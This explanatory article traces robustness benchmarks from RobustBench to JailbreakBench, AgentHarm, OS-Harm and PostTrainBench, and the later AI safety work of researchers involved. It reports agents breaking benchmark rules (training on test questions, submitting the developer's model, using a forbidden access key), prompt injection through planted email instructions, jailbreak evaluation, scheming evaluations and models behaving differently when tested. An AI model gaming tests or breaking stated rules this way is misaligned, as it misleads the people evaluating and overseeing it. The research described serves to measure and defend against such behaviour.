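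Lorenz and colleagues have a stronger case when they doubt that a high rank carries over to practical use. Croce and colleagues had also cautioned against that inference, and Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as a necessary but not sufficient condition. In an example from the RobustBench instructions, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy fog added, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption. A later leaderboard, MultiRobustBench, tests each model against nine types of attack, including colour changes and elastic distortions, at 20 strengths.

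### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on robust models rarely report how accurate a comparable ordinary model would be, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust. The 98 CIFAR-10 models classify 87.5% of unaltered pictures correctly on average, 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary model. The gap is 29.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 17.9 on ImageNet.

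Those gaps exaggerate the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models may also have better designs or more training data. Bunzel therefore compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, or of a closely related architecture if no figure existed for the same one. The average gap fell to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used a related architecture. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points.

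RobustBench lists every model's ordinary accuracy, so readers can see how much of it robust models lose. The last row of the CIFAR-10 table is an ordinary network with 94.78%. The most robust network of the same architecture has 92.16%, only 2.6 points lower, although it also trained on 20 million synthetic images. Bunzel's reference value for that architecture is 96.0%, which would make the gap 3.8 points. With either baseline, the best recent CIFAR-10 models lose much less accuracy than the average suggests. But on CIFAR-100, even the ten most robust models are on average 21 points behind the best ordinary one.

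Adversarial training lowers accuracy, and Hesse and colleagues found that on ImageNet it also made performance more uneven across classes, though it improved robustness to pictures in unfamiliar styles, such as sketches.

### The defences that the rules exclude

RobustBench excludes defences that run an optimisation procedure while classifying. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues, including Hein and researchers from DeepMind, conceded that RobustBench's restrictions "may unnecessarily limit" the development of robust models. They examined nine of the excluded defences by hand. Some are meant to clean each picture before it is classified, and others adjust the classifier itself for each picture.

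The table lists each defence by its authors. It gives the robust accuracy they reported, the robust accuracy Croce, Gowal and colleagues measured, and the robust accuracy of the underlying classifier without the defence, all in percent on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how much longer classification took with the defence.

| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Without the defence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
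| Kang and colleagues | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Chen and colleagues (smaller changes) | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Qian and colleagues | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
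| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

All nine reported figures were too high. Four defences made an already robust classifier weaker, and a fifth made no difference. Yoon and colleagues' defence gave the largest improvement, raising the robust accuracy of a classifier with no robustness to 33.7%, but ordinary adversarial training does better and takes a fraction of the computation to run.

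The error in the first row came from the way Kang and colleagues used AutoAttack. They ran it on the underlying classifier and then tested the defended classifier on the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it finds no adversarial example. The underlying classifier was fairly robust, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. The defended classifier scored 60.9% with this procedure, but only 52.2% when the team made Auto-PGD alter every image.

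A larger version of this defence is on the leaderboard. Its accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% under a similar transferred attack, below the 66.56% of the classifier it builds on. RobustBench now marks both this entry and the network of Xiao and colleagues as potentially unreliable.

These results mostly justify the restriction, since AutoAttack was not designed for such defences and would have given misleading scores. Nine defences are too small a sample to show that the approach is hopeless, and the team still considered it promising and published recommendations for testing it.

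### A test of the attacks

AutoAttack's fixed settings do not protect users from a faulty implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that compares 102 attacks on nine networks. Each attack gets the same computing budget, measured by the number of times it runs the network forwards or computes a gradient.

To score an attack, AttackBench plots a network's robust accuracy under that attack against the size of the permitted change. It then finds the lowest accuracy that any tested attack reached at each size. An attack that matches these lowest accuracies at every size gets an optimality of 100%. They are only the best known results, so a score of 100% does not prove that no stronger attack exists.

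Auto-PGD, the main component of AutoAttack, was among the four attacks that consistently did best, though it needed more computation than one of its rivals. The version in the AdvLib library scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in another library, ART, scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues say that differences like this often come from small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A paper that reports a result for Auto-PGD may therefore have used a much weaker version of the attack.

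### JailbreakBench

A similar problem arose with *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to produce content it was trained to refuse. By 2024 there were many attacks and defences, but nobody could compare their published success rates. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) set up a public leaderboard and cited RobustBench as the equivalent for images. Five of RobustBench's eight authors (Croce, Andriushchenko, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Flammarion) took part, but Hein did not.

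The benchmark has 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Just over half were new, and the rest came from earlier collections. Each harmful request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request about setting up a fake charity is paired with one about businesses that have illegally used donations. The harmless requests show whether a model resists jailbreaks only because it refuses everything.

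An image benchmark can score an answer by comparing two labels, but someone has to decide whether a language model's response is harmful, which is slow to do by hand. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges on 300 prompts and responses, using the majority vote of three experts as the correct answer. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless cases judged harmful | Harmful cases missed |
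|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching by fixed rules | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The choice of judge could thus greatly change a result. A paper that used text matching would have counted many harmless answers as successful attacks, while one that used the first Llama Guard would have missed most of the attacks that did succeed. Even the best judge was wrong in about one case in eleven. Neighbouring models on RobustBench can differ by less than a tenth of a point, and a benchmark with 100 requests and a judge like this could not reliably detect such small differences.

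Chao and colleagues kept much of RobustBench's approach. They published the prompts behind each result, supplied code for loading models and defences, and invited submissions. They standardised how to evaluate defences but left the choice of attacks open, with no equivalent of AutoAttack for language models, because they expected different defences to need different attacks. They note that when a defence is added to an existing model, reusing prompts that worked on the undefended model shows only the minimum an attacker could achieve.

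Within two months of the benchmark's preliminary release, several papers by other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, had used its requests, stored prompts or instructions for the judge.

### Why language models are harder to test

In 2025, Schwinn et al. and Rando et al. independently concluded that research on language models is repeating the mistakes of earlier research on image models, under worse conditions.

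Part of the difficulty is that attacks on language models have no natural limit. In image research, a small change to a picture should not change the right answer, so researchers can define the threat model by the size of the change. A language model should withhold certain content whatever the prompt, and Rando and colleagues see no comparable limit on prompts that would make comparisons between attacks fair. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model.

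Automatic attacks are also weaker against language models than against image classifiers. With full access to an undefended image classifier, a good attack succeeds almost every time, so a low success rate against a defence is evidence that the defence works. Schwinn and colleagues report that automatic attacks on language models often fail even when there is no defence, and that skilled people still do better. Image researchers could also check a test by lifting all limits on the attack. If robust accuracy did not fall to zero, the test was broken. This check is lost with language models, where an unlimited automatic attack may fail simply because it searches badly.

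Judges introduce errors of their own. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence which filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because both miss the same harmful answers. Schwinn and colleagues add that a single score can mix different things. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, though some developers never trained their models to avoid it.

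Finally, mistakes may go undiscovered for longer in research on language models than in research on image models. Outsiders broke more than 50 published image defences, often with modest resources. Language models cost far more to run, and companies change their commercial models without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat an experiment.

Schwinn and colleagues want to keep the image benchmarks' public leaderboards, shared code, open models and measurable goals. They suggest starting with narrow tasks that need no judge. For example, a researcher could train a model to reveal a secret key only after a particular hidden input, then test whether an attack obtains the key. Such a task certainly has a solution, and anyone can check whether the attack found it. Rando and colleagues also favour well-defined problems for scientific work, though they accept that showing a real system's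 weakness can be valuable even when nobody can define the harm precisely.

Researchers have continued to rank systems under the same conditions. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that compares the safeguards of four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to their proposal. Real products surround the model with filters and monitoring, and a simplified test could miss weaknesses in the rest of the system, much as tests with small pixel changes miss failures caused by fog. They also think language may be easier to defend than images in one respect. Separate classifiers that read the prompts and answers have had strong results against harmful requests because they can recognise harmful meaning in the text, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label.

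## Where the students went, 2023 to 2026

When JailbreakBench appeared in 2024, Andriushchenko and Croce were both at EPFL, working with Flammarion. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists four by Croce from 2025, all about language models or the transformer networks behind them. Flammarion co-authored all four, Andriushchenko three and Hein none, though Croce and Hein were still publishing together in 2024. Andriushchenko and Croce used random search, the method behind Square Attack, in their work on the safety of language models.

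### Andriushchenko: testing AI agents

Andriushchenko finished his doctorate in 2024 and stayed at EPFL as a postdoctoral researcher. He then returned to Tübingen, though not to Hein's group. His own AI Safety and Alignment group started on 1 September 2025, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. The group belongs to the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and focuses on *agents*, language models connected to tools so that they can carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

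He was also one of three chapter leads for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the second report in the series, which the British government commissioned and Yoshua Bengio chaired. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*, he oversaw the sections on what general-purpose AI can do now and may do later. More than 100 experts wrote the report, which describes risks and technical remedies but does not recommend policies.

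Andriushchenko gave his own opinions more bluntly in *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, a set of slides from September 2025, where he wrote that "AGI (whatever that means) is coming and we are underprepared". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He still saw obstacles to it in memory, vision and learning on the job. He thought universities had a special role because they can give an independent view and work on longer-term problems.

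In the slides, Andriushchenko presents the safety of language models as a continuation of the work on images. He begins with a picture of a cat that a classifier labels "vending machine" after a tiny change, then describes the safeguards of language models as similarly brittle. He lists as an open question whether anyone can derive robustness guarantees for AI safety. Such guarantees exist for small changes to a picture, as in his 2017 paper with Hein, but he asks what a meaningful one would look like for a language model. He also asks whether safety is possible at all for models that anyone can download, since further training easily removes their safeguards.

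### AgentHarm and OS-Harm

A jailbroken chatbot produces harmful text, but a jailbroken agent might also act on it. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests agents for this kind of misuse. It contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, with variations bringing the total to 440. The team came mainly from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute.

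AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses harmful tasks and whether a jailbroken agent can still complete them. It includes the second test because an attack can damage the model's competence while removing its refusals, and an agent that agrees to commit fraud but fails at every step is less dangerous than its answers suggest. As in JailbreakBench, the harmful tasks have harmless counterparts. Princeton researchers run a version of AgentHarm, the *AgentHarm Benchmark*, on their own leaderboard, HAL.

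OS-Harm, a later benchmark, has agents operate an ordinary computer through its screen. Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Harm*, a team that included Croce, Flammarion and Andriushchenko, wrote 150 tasks that use programs such as email clients, browsers and code editors. The tasks cover three sources of harm:

- **Deliberate misuse.** The user asks for something harmful.
- **Prompt injection.** The user's request is harmless, but someone has planted instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email.
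- **Misbehaviour by the model.** Nobody intends harm, and the agent takes an unsafe action anyway.

The models they tested, including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, complied with many of the harmful requests. According to Paper Notes' *OS-Harm*, a summary of the paper, the unsafe rate for misuse was up to 70%, and agents followed basic injected instructions 20% of the time. Nobody adapted those instructions to a particular agent, so 20% is a minimum. All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

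An automatic judge scored the runs. Kuntz and colleagues compared its judgments with those of human annotators using the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number and is 1 for a perfect match. The judge's F1 score was 0.76 for whether the agent had completed the task and 0.79 for whether it had behaved safely. The judge is accurate enough to show that a model is often unsafe, but not to rank two similar models.

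### PostTrainBench: can agents train other models?

Andriushchenko has more recently studied whether agents can do AI research. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests them on one part of it, *post-training*, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Ben Rank is a doctoral student in Andriushchenko's group, and several co-authors work in Tübingen, but Hein was not involved.

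Each agent gets a small raw model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. It gets no starter code or training data, so it has to write the training program and find or make the data itself, then hand in a trained model. There are four raw models and seven tests, so a complete evaluation takes 28 runs. The agent may not train on the test questions, tamper with the scoring or hand in a different model. A separate language model checks each run for violations, and any run it flags gets the raw model's original score.

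In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Google model's programming ability. It found a public dataset and wrote a filter to keep test questions out. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and started again. The trained model solved 37.3% of the problems, up from none, and the agent's fees were $4.62.

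To get one overall score, Rank and colleagues weight each test by

w = 1 / (score of the official model − score of the raw model),

and rescale the weights to add up to 1. The official model is the developer's own post-trained version. On function calling, where a model must write a correct command for another program, the gap is 85.0 − 1.5 = 83.5 points. On graduate-level science it is 36.2 − 8.5 = 27.7, so a point gained in science counts three times as much.

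The table gives the scores in percent, averaged over the four raw models. "With examples" means that the raw model had no training, but its prompt included a few solved examples. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent.

| Test | Raw model | With examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
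| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The best agent tripled the raw score, but this is less impressive next to the second column, where a few examples in the prompt, with no training, were enough for 18.1%. Only five of the 22 ranked agents did better. Opus 4.6 led the examples by 5.1 points. With the weights above, function calling alone contributes about 5.5 points to that lead, so the agent did slightly worse than the examples on the other six tests combined. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the prompts with examples used a different format. But it fits Rank and colleagues' explanation that raw models often fail because they give answers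 in the wrong form, which a little training fixes. They expected progress up to about 30% to be fairly easy, and the rest to need harder methods. Nearly all the agents used the simplest method, training the model to imitate good answers.

Agents sometimes beat the companies on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Google model to score 89% on a function-calling test, compared with 67% for Google's official version, which was trained for many purposes rather than for that one test.

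The scores were also rising fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% about six months later.

### Agents that broke the rules

In an audit of newly added agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of cheating by five of them. Several agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. After repeatedly failing to train a usable model, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's official model and recorded this in a code comment. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use an OpenAI access key to generate training data, but after hours of failed attempts it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

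They single out Opus 4.6, which had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. They infer that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, and that cheating will become harder to detect. The prediction is plausible, but the evidence linking cheating to capability is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 1.6 points lower, in second place, and had no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, two of the weaker agents, both cheated. The judge may also have missed some cheating or flagged innocent runs, as they acknowledge.

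The audit does establish that agents break explicit rules under ordinary conditions, when nobody has tried to make them misbehave. The problem soon drew public attention. In July 2026, Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with expert comment, issued a statement by Andriushchenko on an OpenAI model that had exploited a weakness in its test environment.

Other researchers are now trying to raise the scores. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) describes an agent system for post-training and compares it with newer agents such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on all 28 combinations. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several more systems that improved results, mostly by giving the agent a more structured procedure, and aims to train the skill into the model itself. Rank and colleagues built the benchmark to track the automation of AI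 research and study its risks, but it also gives developers a target and so may speed up that automation. RobustBench did not have this problem because more robust image classifiers pose little danger.

Automation is a high priority for Andriushchenko. The topics he lists for MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with AI safety mentors, include the risks of automating AI research, the bottlenecks that might slow AI self-improvement, and the automation of safety research. They also include privacy and new alignment methods.

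He also shares a two-year British government grant with Sahar Abdelnabi and Jonas Geiping, two other group leaders at the institute. The team will study whether models can detect that they are being tested and whether they then behave differently, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*. Such a change in behaviour would undermine any safety test, however strong. Gradient masking could also make a test misleading, but it doesn't depend on an image classifier detecting the attack.

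He told the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on new technologies, that DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have used benchmarks he co-wrote, and that he has helped look for weaknesses in OpenAI and Anthropic models.

### Croce: from pixels to several kinds of data

Croce spent two years in Flammarion's laboratory after his doctorate. In October 2025 he became an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland and a principal investigator at the new ELLIS Institute Finland. He now studies models that handle several kinds of data together, such as images and text. He works on their resistance to jailbreaks and to *backdoors*, hidden triggers planted during training, and on whether their ratings of image similarity match people's.

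In Aalto University's *The research puzzle*, Croce points out that adversarial examples show that features that matter a great deal to people may not matter to a model, and vice versa. "Why this happens is a mystery," he says, and he considers the mismatch a safety and legal concern. He wants to extend his earlier work on benchmarks to generative AI.

In the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*, he says that what he learnt in Tübingen about doing research still influences his work. He remembers enjoying the rush before conference deadlines, and says it taught him to set priorities and plan his work. Now that he supervises students himself, he tries to recreate the atmosphere of Hein's group.

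### Schlarmann: protecting the part that sees

*Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann's best-known paper, written with Singh, Croce, Hein and others, extends adversarial training to vision-language models, which combine pictures with language. It applies the training to the image encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model. The encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, that represents what the picture shows. Many vision-language models use CLIP's encoder to process images. The language model receives only the embedding, so an attacker who can shift the embedding with a few small pixel changes can control what information the language model gets about the picture.

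Schlarmann and colleagues adapted adversarial training so that it didn't need a correct label for each picture, as it ordinarily does. They searched for the small change to a picture that moved its embedding furthest, then trained the encoder to bring that embedding back to the one the original encoder gave the unaltered picture. If this works, everything built on the encoder receives nearly the same input whether or not someone has manipulated the picture. Because the embeddings of normal pictures hardly move, developers can swap in the new encoder without retraining the language model. The method can't help against jailbreaks written as text, which never pass through the encoder.

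The method uses the same threat model as the group's earlier work. In a follow-up, also from 2024, Croce, Schlarmann, Singh and Hein reported that robust CLIP encoders are better at measuring how similar two pictures look to people, one of the subjects Croce continued to work on in Finland. Hein's page does not list Schlarmann among the researchers who have left.

### Meinke: what models know about their situation

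Meinke changed subject more abruptly. ML Anthology lists eight publications by Meinke. The six from 2020 to 2022 are all with Hein and concern image classifiers or their detection of unfamiliar inputs. The two from 2023 and 2024 are with Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, and concern *situational awareness*, a language model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.

The first was a short workshop paper by Rudolf Laine, Meinke and Evans. It grew into the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of questions and tasks that check, for example, whether a model can recognise its own writing or tell a test from real use. The subject is related to Meinke's earlier work on unfamiliar inputs, but the dataset only measures behaviour on a set of questions and provides no certificates or worst-case bounds.

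Meinke left Tübingen in 2023, and the university lists Meinke's next employer as Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, co-authored the dataset and also took his doctorate in Tübingen, but under Philipp Hennig. At Apollo, Meinke led a 2024 evaluation which found that several leading models could scheme, meaning they could covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Meinke also co-authored a 2025 study with OpenAI that trained models not to act covertly. Covert behaviour became much rarer but did not disappear, and some of the improvement may have come from models noticing that they were being tested. Situational awareness thus made safety harder to measure in practice, a problem that Andriushchenko's British grant is meant to address.

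### Augustin, Bitterwolf and Hein

Augustin also worked in Hein's group on hallucination in vision-language models, which sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. This error resembles the overconfidence of the earlier image classifiers. Augustin is now at Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. The university's list gives no employer for Bitterwolf, only the words "in stealth mode".

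Hein has moved in the same direction as his former students. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with risks from advanced AI, had earlier recommended $300,000 over three years for his research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Schmidt Sciences funds his newer project with Geiping, which studies how and why AI systems become less safe when they operate for long periods. It has listed the project under both "AI Safety Science" and "Science of Trustworthy AI". The AI Safety Science programme began with 27 projects and $10 million, according to *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025). Schmidt Sciences also lists Andriushchenko, Hein's former master's student, under Science of Trustworthy AI, and Geiping collaborates with both of them.
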